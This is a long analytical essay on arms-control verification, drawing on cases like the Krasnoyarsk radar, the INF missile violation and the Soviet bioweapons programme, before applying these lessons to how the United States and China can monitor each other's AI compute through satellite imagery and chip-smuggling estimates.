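Chilton had given the best answer to McCain a few minutes earlier, when Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, questioned him. Chilton repeated his warning about worst-case planning and agreed that such planning would mean a larger force than the United States might otherwise need. A treaty can therefore be useful even if no likely violation would threaten American retaliation, because it lets planners stop hedging against forces they cannot see. The strength of the American deterrent also makes the treaty easier to verify, because inspectors do not need to detect a few dozen extra warheads if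 Russia would gain little from them.

This answer is weak because it assumes that extra Russian warheads are harmless in one argument and dangerous in the other. Miller testified that even large-scale cheating would leave American submarines at sea and bombers on alert unaffected. If so, those forces would also survive a large Russian build-up without a treaty, and the United States would have little reason to buy more weapons in response. Under the planning rule, a shortfall would do so little harm that the planner would not prepare for the worst case at all, and inspections would save hardly any money.

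Both arguments can be right because the United States wants more from its nuclear forces than the ability to retaliate. It also aims at Russian military targets and tries to reassure its allies, and Congress would dislike being visibly behind. Extra Russian warheads would make all of this harder whether Russia added them legally or secretly, so cheating would matter more than Chilton first suggested. When Levin asked about the cost of a larger force, Chilton said only that someone would still have to decide what to invest in response to the uncertainty. New START's inspections probably did save the United States something, but no one at the hearing put a figure on it.

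### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Three known violations show how these standards have worked in practice. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. Such radars take a long time to build, so banning them gave each side years of warning. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border.

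The Abalakovo radar was already about half built when the United States noticed it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared it with similar Soviet radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Soviet accounts later put the start at around 1979, which would mean the United States took about four years to notice a building the height of a tower block. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long northern winter nights. Thomas Dewey of the Heritage Foundation put the delay at about 18 months and thought American analysts had missed the radar because they had no reason to look there (Dewey 1987, in *The Verification Issue*).

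American analysts found the Soviet radar in time by Nitze's standard, since they did not expect its exterior to be finished until 1986. The photographic analysts judged that it was for early warning, because its antennas tilted at the same angle as those of other early-warning radars, but senior Reagan administration officials stressed that it could manage a missile defence and called it the most threatening Soviet violation in a decade. Even so, the Pentagon had not asked for money to offset it by the time arms talks resumed in 1985, and the head of the arms control agency said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

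The United States used diplomatic pressure instead. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites, but a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that it contradicted the ABM Treaty (published by George Washington University). In 1987 the Soviet government showed the site to three members of Congress and then halted construction. In 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would promise to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and said that removing the radar would open the way to a treaty on strategic arms (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989).

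The Soviet Union gained no military benefit from the radar because it never put it into operation. It took six years to concede the violation, and did so under a leader who wanted better relations and new agreements. Meanwhile, the radar had damaged arms control. The Reagan administration often cited it as a reason for abandoning SALT II (*Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, Los Angeles Times).

### The missile that broke the INF Treaty

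The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and the two sides then relied on their own intelligence. Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s and first tested it around 2008.

Dan Coats, then the American Director of National Intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the programme. Russia first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Analysts who looked at either kind of test separately could have thought it was legal. To detect the violation, they had to recognise that both involved the same missile.

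By about the end of 2011, roughly three years after the first tests, American officials had concluded that there was a problem. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed and later claimed that its range was only 480 kilometres. Russia had deployed the missile by early 2017, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

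Monitors had therefore given about five years' warning before deployment. During those years the United States mainly complained, which did not stop Russia. Washington announced sanctions on the missile's makers and research on a missile of its own only in December 2017, after Russia had deployed its missile. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that the missiles gave Russia no military advantage in Europe from their locations at the time. By that judgement the violation was not yet militarily significant, but it still contributed to the end of the treaty.

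The delay also mattered politically. Bryan Smith, a former Senate intelligence staffer, argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) that senators would have rejected New START if they had known about the missile when they voted in December 2010. The treaty passed with only a few votes to spare, so he may well be right.

### A biological programme without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States accepted the treaty partly because it planned to comply anyway.

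The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing, and in the mid-1970s set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work. The anthrax leak of April 1979, which killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, gave Western governments their first strong evidence. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

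It had taken about five years to find strong evidence of a violation and about 15 to learn its scale. By then the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and could produce some agents by the tonne. Verification had clearly failed Nitze's test. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed that year to let the two countries visit suspect sites, but the visits ended within a few years and never included the main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

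Inspectors might have helped, but their task would have been difficult. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley notes, and Soviet officials concealed a good deal from the Western experts they admitted in 1991. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues score the verification arrangements of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the Biological Weapons Convention about 19, the INF Treaty 54 and START 59. In these cases, the treaty with the lowest score had the largest and longest violation. But the scores are based on what a treaty provides for, and the INF Treaty's inspections had ended before Russia built its missile.

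Many other agreements have no oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four groups: those with independent verification, those with self-reporting by states, those with only consultation between the parties, and those with no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, making that the largest group. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

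This came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are rather loose. For example, it lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although the two sides monitored SALT from outside each other's territory. It also doesn't show how often states broke the agreements that nobody checked. Some agreements needed little checking because the parties didn't want to do what they had banned. Still, governments have often signed agreements that would fail both the "adequate" and the "effective" standard.

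### Would stricter standards have helped?

Dewey thought the record showed that the assumptions behind "adequate" verification were false. Its supporters had expected the possibility of detection alone to deter the Soviet Union, and had assumed that secret gains would be too small to matter. He argued that the Soviets had cheated anyway, gained militarily and faced almost no consequences. He wanted on-site inspections, including short-notice visits to suspicious sites, but conceded that even with these, inspectors might not find missiles in such a large country.

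Better monitoring would probably have made the most difference in the biological case. With the radar and the cruise missile, the United States knew about each violation years before it could do much military harm, and the harder problem was deciding how to respond. Colin Gray argued in 1985 that Washington should not negotiate new agreements without a responsible policy for dealing with Soviet cheating on the old ones. A government could adopt such a policy without adding inspectors.

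Smith objects instead that New START allowed too much. Russia could test a missile with many warheads, declare that it carried one, and keep the others in storage for a crisis. He cites an estimate that Russia could quickly increase the number of warheads on its missiles by about a third. Because the treaty allowed this, Russia had less reason to cheat, and Smith accepts that it appeared to comply. He would bring back START's fixed warhead count for each type of missile and the permanent monitors outside the Votkinsk missile factory. In 1991 the Pentagon estimated the yearly operating cost of monitoring Votkinsk and an American plant in Utah at $12.4 million.

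That would be a small sacrifice for a better upper limit on the Russian threat. But the United States had even more room to add warheads than Russia did, and was counting on that room to respond to any Russian cheating. A treaty that closed Smith's loophole would also reduce the American ability to respond.

Stricter standards can also prevent agreements. Krass warned that a government that insisted on unambiguous verification would have to give up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The demand for seven inspections was only one reason the 1963 talks fell short of such a ban, and three inspections a year would have missed some secret tests. But without a ban, the two countries later carried out more than a thousand underground tests, all of them legal at the time.

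## When does more insight make rivalry worse?

Inspectors who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. According to a top secret American paper from 1963 that they quote, Moscow disliked inspections mainly because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and help the United States strike Soviet forces.

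### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something both want, and B can secretly invest in new arms. Each year A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly step, such as an arms build-up or an attack, which ends the bargaining. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest. Investing costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment fails, A detects it with probability τ. Satellites and spies give A some chance of detection, and inspectors would raise it. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once, but B is then stronger and can demand more.

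In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms in return. B keeps its promise if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k.

S is the surplus the deal creates, everything the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. It is also the most A can offer B for complying. W is what conflict would be worth to B once it had the new arms, and V is what B would get if the deal collapsed. δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts benefits arriving a year later. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

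Suppose δ is 0.9 and the whole dispute is worth 10. Without a deal, an arms race would leave A with 5 and B with 4, so S is 1. An attempt to arm costs B 0.2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, and success would raise the value of conflict to B from 4 to 9.5. The right side of the condition is about 0.30. If satellites and spies detect 10 per cent of failed attempts, the left side is only 0.17, so B would cheat. To deter B, A needs a detection probability of about 25 per cent, which requires B to let inspectors in.

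If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting the new weapons were. Coe and Vaynman also show that this access would never have to be perfect, because B gains from the deal and would keep it even if punishment for cheating were not certain. This is strong theoretical support for partial verification.

However, inspectors do learn other things. In the example, B could expel them and start arming openly, which would be worth about 4.33 to B. The deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 5.67 for A. If A learned so much about B's forces from inspections that conflict became worth more than 5.67 to A, A would break the deal. B would foresee this and refuse to admit the inspectors. The table assumes that each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability of detection also shifts 0.4 units of value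 from B to A in a conflict.

| Chance of detecting cheating | Chance needed to deter B | Value of conflict to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no access) | 25% | 5.0 | B cheats |
| 20% | 30% | 5.4 | B cheats |
| 30% | 34% | 5.8 | Both would break the deal |
| 40% | 39% | 6.2 | A breaks the deal |
| 50% | 43% | 6.6 | A breaks the deal |

No level of access satisfies both sides. The chance of detection needed to deter B rises because A, with a better alternative, will leave B less. If each step shifted only 0.2 to A, access that gave a 30 or 40 per cent chance of detection would satisfy both sides. Negotiators may therefore do better to look for inspections that reveal less about other things than to argue over the number of inspections.

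### Warships between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of one. It might miss a small excess in tonnage but expected to notice a large one.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscription gave France and other countries reserves they could call up quickly, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have monitored both, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after the First World War. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low and did not want anyone to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was counting on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, and might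 have stopped believing that promise if it had seen the shortages. American officials worried that Japan would learn how weak their defenses in the Philippines were.

These records show that officials took the trade-off seriously and help explain why the powers limited battleships but not bombers. But good monitoring could not preserve the naval treaties. They broke down in the 1930s after Japan and Germany turned against them, although everyone could still count battleships.

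### Missiles in the Cold War

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Eight years later the two countries signed the first SALT agreements, which relied on satellites for verification. The agreements limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could photograph launchers.

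Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, but they also mention that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, so it had less reason to refuse. Better satellites made the agreement possible to verify, but they probably don't fully explain why Moscow wanted it.

The INF Treaty is a better test because the negotiators changed the inspections themselves. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all. The two sides settled on a more limited system, with permanent monitors at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with the same first stage as the banned SS-20.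 American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could tell the two apart by the size of the second stage without revealing the rest of the missile's design.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had come to think that the generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a milder trade-off made the treaty possible. It is hard to tell, though, whether the leaders' new view of inspections led them to want a treaty or resulted from wanting one.

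Coe and Vaynman's other case is Iraq, where inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have helped it overthrow Saddam Hussein. By their count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share indicates how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Which technologies make the trade-off worse

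The trade-off depends partly on how easily inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology, and partly on how closely the technology is integrated with other military and commercial activities. Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same enrichment plant can produce uranium for reactors or bombs, so inspectors need close access. But most nuclear plants are separate from a country's other military activities, so inspectors there learn little about its army or navy. This helps explain why so many governments accept the IAEA's inspectors. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but inspectors at shipyards and naval bases could learn many other secrets, so governments have mostly relied on their own intelligence to count rivals' warships.

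Space technology had become difficult in both ways by the late 1970s. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans said they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help might disclose too much about American satellites.

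AI software seems likely to raise both problems. The same model can analyse satellite photographs for an army or invoices for a company, and inspectors who examined it closely might learn things of great military and commercial value. Governments could instead agree on how they will use AI and watch for the effects, but they would then detect some violations only after the damage was done.

### New tools for monitoring

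Better monitoring technology can make the trade-off milder or more severe. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks whether a tool works from outside a country, whether it helps a state hide things, and whether the monitoring state can prove how little it is collecting, which she calls "demonstrable control". A fixed camera has a good deal of demonstrable control, because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector has less, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers.

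Small commercial satellites do well on this test. They photograph the ground with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relies on them exposes the host to little extra risk. Drones can follow mobile weapons better than satellites can, but they do less well on the test because a host that let them in could not be sure that they kept to the agreed route.

Vaynman thinks AI will help states analyse the data they already collect but make them less willing to admit inspectors. A host state might roughly know what a human analyst could learn from a photograph of a factory, but it cannot know what a rival's AI could infer by combining the photograph with thousands of other pieces of data. To reassure the host, the inspecting state might have to reveal how its AI works, which is probably also secret. She suggests that rivals develop special-purpose monitoring tools together, as American and Soviet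 experts sometimes did during the Cold War. AI has become far more capable since she wrote, which has probably increased both the benefit and the worry.

### Secrecy can protect a weaker state

A state with few nuclear weapons may rely on its rival not knowing exactly how many it has or where it keeps them. In 2013, China's nuclear force was small enough that an American first strike might conceivably have destroyed it. The Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang argued that year in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that China deterred such an attack mainly because no American president could be sure of destroying every missile.

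Suppose the weaker state has 20 missiles and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 per cent. If inspections raised the chance for each missile to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 would rise to 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 98 per cent. What seems a small gain in information about each missile can therefore make a first strike much more tempting.

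Something like this happened in 1961. In early September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear bases in case the Berlin crisis led to war. The plan seemed feasible because American officials were learning how few long-range weapons the Soviet Union had. Kaysen thought it might succeed but could not promise that it would destroy every Soviet weapon, and Kennedy did not adopt it. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The satellites that had reassured Americans about the missile gap had made Soviet leaders less secure, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range weapons.

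This is a good argument against revealing where vulnerable weapons are, but a weaker one against all verification. A state can disclose how many missiles it has while keeping mobile launchers and submarines hidden. Some information is also no longer secret. Vaynman points out that admitting inspectors to a base reveals little about its location if commercial satellites have already photographed it.

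Secrecy also loses some of its value as a force grows. An attacker with even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. China now has several hundred warheads, so it depends less on secrecy than it did when Wu wrote. Meanwhile, secrecy increasingly harms China, because the uncertainty that might deter an American attack also gives American planners a reason to prepare for a larger Chinese force.

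### Knowing the score in a race

Rivals in a technology race may take more risks once they know how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI does not work safely, everyone suffers a disaster. All the teams have the same level of enmity, meaning how much each would mind a rival's safe victory.

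*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information increases the danger. The table shows an invented case with two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. Neither team gains anything if the other wins.

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

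Teams that know nothing take full care, because taking less would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes exactly as much care as its lead allows. A lead of 1 or more lets it take full care and still win, but a lead of 0.2 limits its care to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Real laboratories and governments know a good deal about their own work, so the effect of insight into a rival is the smaller increase in risk, from 33 to 42 per cent. Whether insight raises or lowers the risk also depends on the assumptions. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, and each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, revealing the rival's capability would reduce the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

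Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They consider two states, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where d is its lead in score and m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.5, the first state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Luck matters a great deal in the first race and hardly at all in the second.

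They find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut back sharply on safety when they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, close observation would be more dangerous in a contest to scale up known AI methods than in a search for new ones.

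They also give a historical example in which ignorance increased the danger. Some scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but fear of a German bomb pushed the work forward. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Knowing who is ahead can be harmful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to less safe choices. Hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model in which a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

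But verifying an agreement need not reveal who is ahead. In both models of racing, the rivals choose how much care to take and cannot agree to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that can stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on while it waits for the others to give up. Evidence that a rival has stopped would help these firms, even if they learned nothing about how good its technology was.

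In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. They may therefore need to know roughly how large the gap is to make the deal, but they don't need perfect monitoring to keep it.

### Staged evidence

A rival can also arrange what observers see. At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, American attachés watched the Soviet Union's new M-4 long-range bombers fly past. According to a story that many histories repeat, ten bombers flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so spectators counted 28. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such bombers within a few years, though it eventually built roughly a hundred. In 1956, Congress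 added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

The story may have been embellished, and the flypast was not the only reason Americans believed in a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in bombers. Analysts also overestimated how many bombers Soviet factories would produce. Still, partial evidence can clearly make worst-case planning worse when the rival chooses which part to show.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a large bomber force, and then sees the rival stage a display of bombers. If the observer believes that a strong rival is three times as likely as a weak one to stage such a display, the estimate rises to 56 per cent. If a weak rival would stage it just as readily, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

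The U-2 flights corrected the mistake because Soviet commanders could not choose which airfields the pilots photographed. New START inspectors had a similar advantage because they picked the missile whose warheads they would count.

New technology makes staging easier. Vaynman describes decoys that exploit weaknesses in image-recognition systems, such as a few stickers that might make an AI mistake a tank for a delivery truck. States can also generate false satellite images. Analysts can usually expose these by comparing them with pictures from other satellites, but this takes time, so a fake may still work if a violation needs to stay hidden for only a few days.

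A rival that hides a large force behind staged evidence of a small one is more dangerous than one that exaggerates. The 1955 flypast led the observer it fooled to buy too many bombers, but a false show of restraint would lead to buying too few. Photographs and data that the host supplies should therefore barely lower a planner's worst-case estimate unless the planner can check them independently.

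### When partial insight calms a rivalry

Satellite reconnaissance made Soviet leaders less secure in 1961, but it helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit their missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had well over a thousand ICBMs, most of them in hardened silos, and a growing fleet of missile submarines. American analysts could count the silos, but the United States could not have destroyed them all. Partial insight is safest when the observed state could survive an attack planned with everything the monitoring reveals.

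Insight is also less likely to worsen rivalry when both sides have it. If only one side can see what its rival is doing, the other still has to plan for the worst and also worries about being watched. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights as a plan for spying. It had less to gain than the United States, since it could already learn a good deal from American newspapers and public records. In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats also objected to spying from space, but they dropped the objection in 1963, after their own country had begun to launch reconnaissance satellites.

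The rival also has to be less threatening than the planner feared. Monitoring that revealed a rapid build-up would give the planner good reason to order more weapons, and the rival might respond. Insight can then calm the rivalry only if the rival would slow down once it knew others were watching, or if the evidence gives the two governments something specific to negotiate about.

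## What can the United States and China see of each other's AI programmes?

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI programmes. Each can still learn a good deal about the other's compute, because large data centres show up in satellite photographs, as missile silos did. It is far harder to learn how the other uses that compute or plans to use it.

### What anyone can see

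Some of the best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI data centres using news reports, company documents and commercial satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

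The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, since nearly all of it turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate from the size and number of the fans how much heat each can remove, and calculate

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and other equipment. Epoch AI divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the supporting hardware, to get the number of chips. It then converts different chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100 chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer. It believes that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Some early errors were larger, as when its analysts misidentified the cooling system of a Microsoft building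 in Wisconsin and put its power at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

China can see American sites more clearly than Americans can see Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Analysts could check their photographs against an investor filing in which SpaceX gave the number of processors in each cluster and their power use. They also know that Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business use the site. For a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* can say only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

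Chip production gives another view, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and leave traces in accounts and customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses such records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A planner can use this limit without knowing how much Huawei actually smuggles.

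Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that China has 24 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity and the United States has 56. A planner who looked only at electricity would put China's computing capacity at over 40 per cent of the American level, about three times what the chip records suggest.

Companies in both countries publish models. Many Chinese laboratories release theirs for anyone to download, so American testers can examine them directly. A published model shows only the minimum its developer can do, because the laboratory may have a better one it has not released.

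### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from the first land clearing in October 2023. Analysts judged a building to be working when they saw coloured streaks over its cooling fans, which showed that the fans were turning, or, in one case, cars parked outside. By August 2026 three buildings were working, with about 170 megawatts of IT power.

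The photographs could not show the chips inside, so Cottier inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. He arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2. As a check, he compared the total cooling capacity of the three working buildings and a fourth (286 megawatts) with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

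Official Chinese figures provide another check, though a rough one. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that, according to local authorities, the wider Horinger zone has about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). If officials counted 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does, the whole zone would have the equivalent of 74,000 H100s, less than the estimate for Huawei's site alone. If they counted 16-bit operations, which chips perform about half as fast, the zone would have the equivalent of about 148,000 H100s, which is compatible with the Huawei estimate.

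The type of chip is probably the most important assumption. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. If Horinger secretly held the same Nvidia chips, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 18 per cent of Colossus 2's total. If its power capacity were also twice the estimate, the figure would be 36 per cent. Horinger is therefore very unlikely to rival the largest American data centre, even if several of the study's assumptions are wrong.

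It also makes a sudden expansion there less likely, and American planners would have plenty of warning of one. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, because earlier buildings took about two years to go from the first shell to full operation.

But a study of one site cannot exclude a larger one elsewhere. Epoch AI has found a bigger Chinese site than Horinger, possibly used by ByteDance, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Many data centres below 100 megawatts are probably missing, and a few larger ones have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

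### Counting smuggled chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have met some of the demand. Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses evidence from both ends of the route to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

At the export end, she collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left legitimate channels. The alleged cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 per cent of which came from two companies' cases. She reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment depends on her guess that investigators had probably detected about 25 per cent of diverted compute, which she based partly on an analogy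 with tax evasion and corporate fraud. She allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

That range greatly changes the estimated total. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators detected 80 per cent of the smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. If they detected 25 per cent, it would be 600,000, and if they detected 10 per cent, 1.5 million. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, just as nobody can directly measure what share of hidden missiles satellites find.

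At the Chinese end, Juniewicz multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each sold in a year. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but each might have sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. She then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers.

| Method | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
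| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all of China's AI compute. Averaging the two estimates makes the combined range narrower than either of theirs, which is reasonable if their errors are mostly independent. They may not be, since both estimates include some of the same press reports and smuggled chips. A planner who thought a shortfall 19 times as harmful as a surplus would plan for the top of the combined range, 1.6 million, and a more cautious planner might prefer 2.3 million.

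Other evidence confirms that smuggling is substantial but gives little indication of the total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. For 2024 alone, the median estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was 140,000 smuggled chips, but it thought the number could be as low as 10,000.

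The estimate makes it unlikely that smuggling has closed the gap in compute, because even 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have been about 7 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But the estimate can't show where the chips are or who uses them. Hundreds of small firms might have a few each, or a government programme might have gathered many of them in one place, which raises the separate question of how large a project could stay hidden.

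It also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates these at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million available to China.

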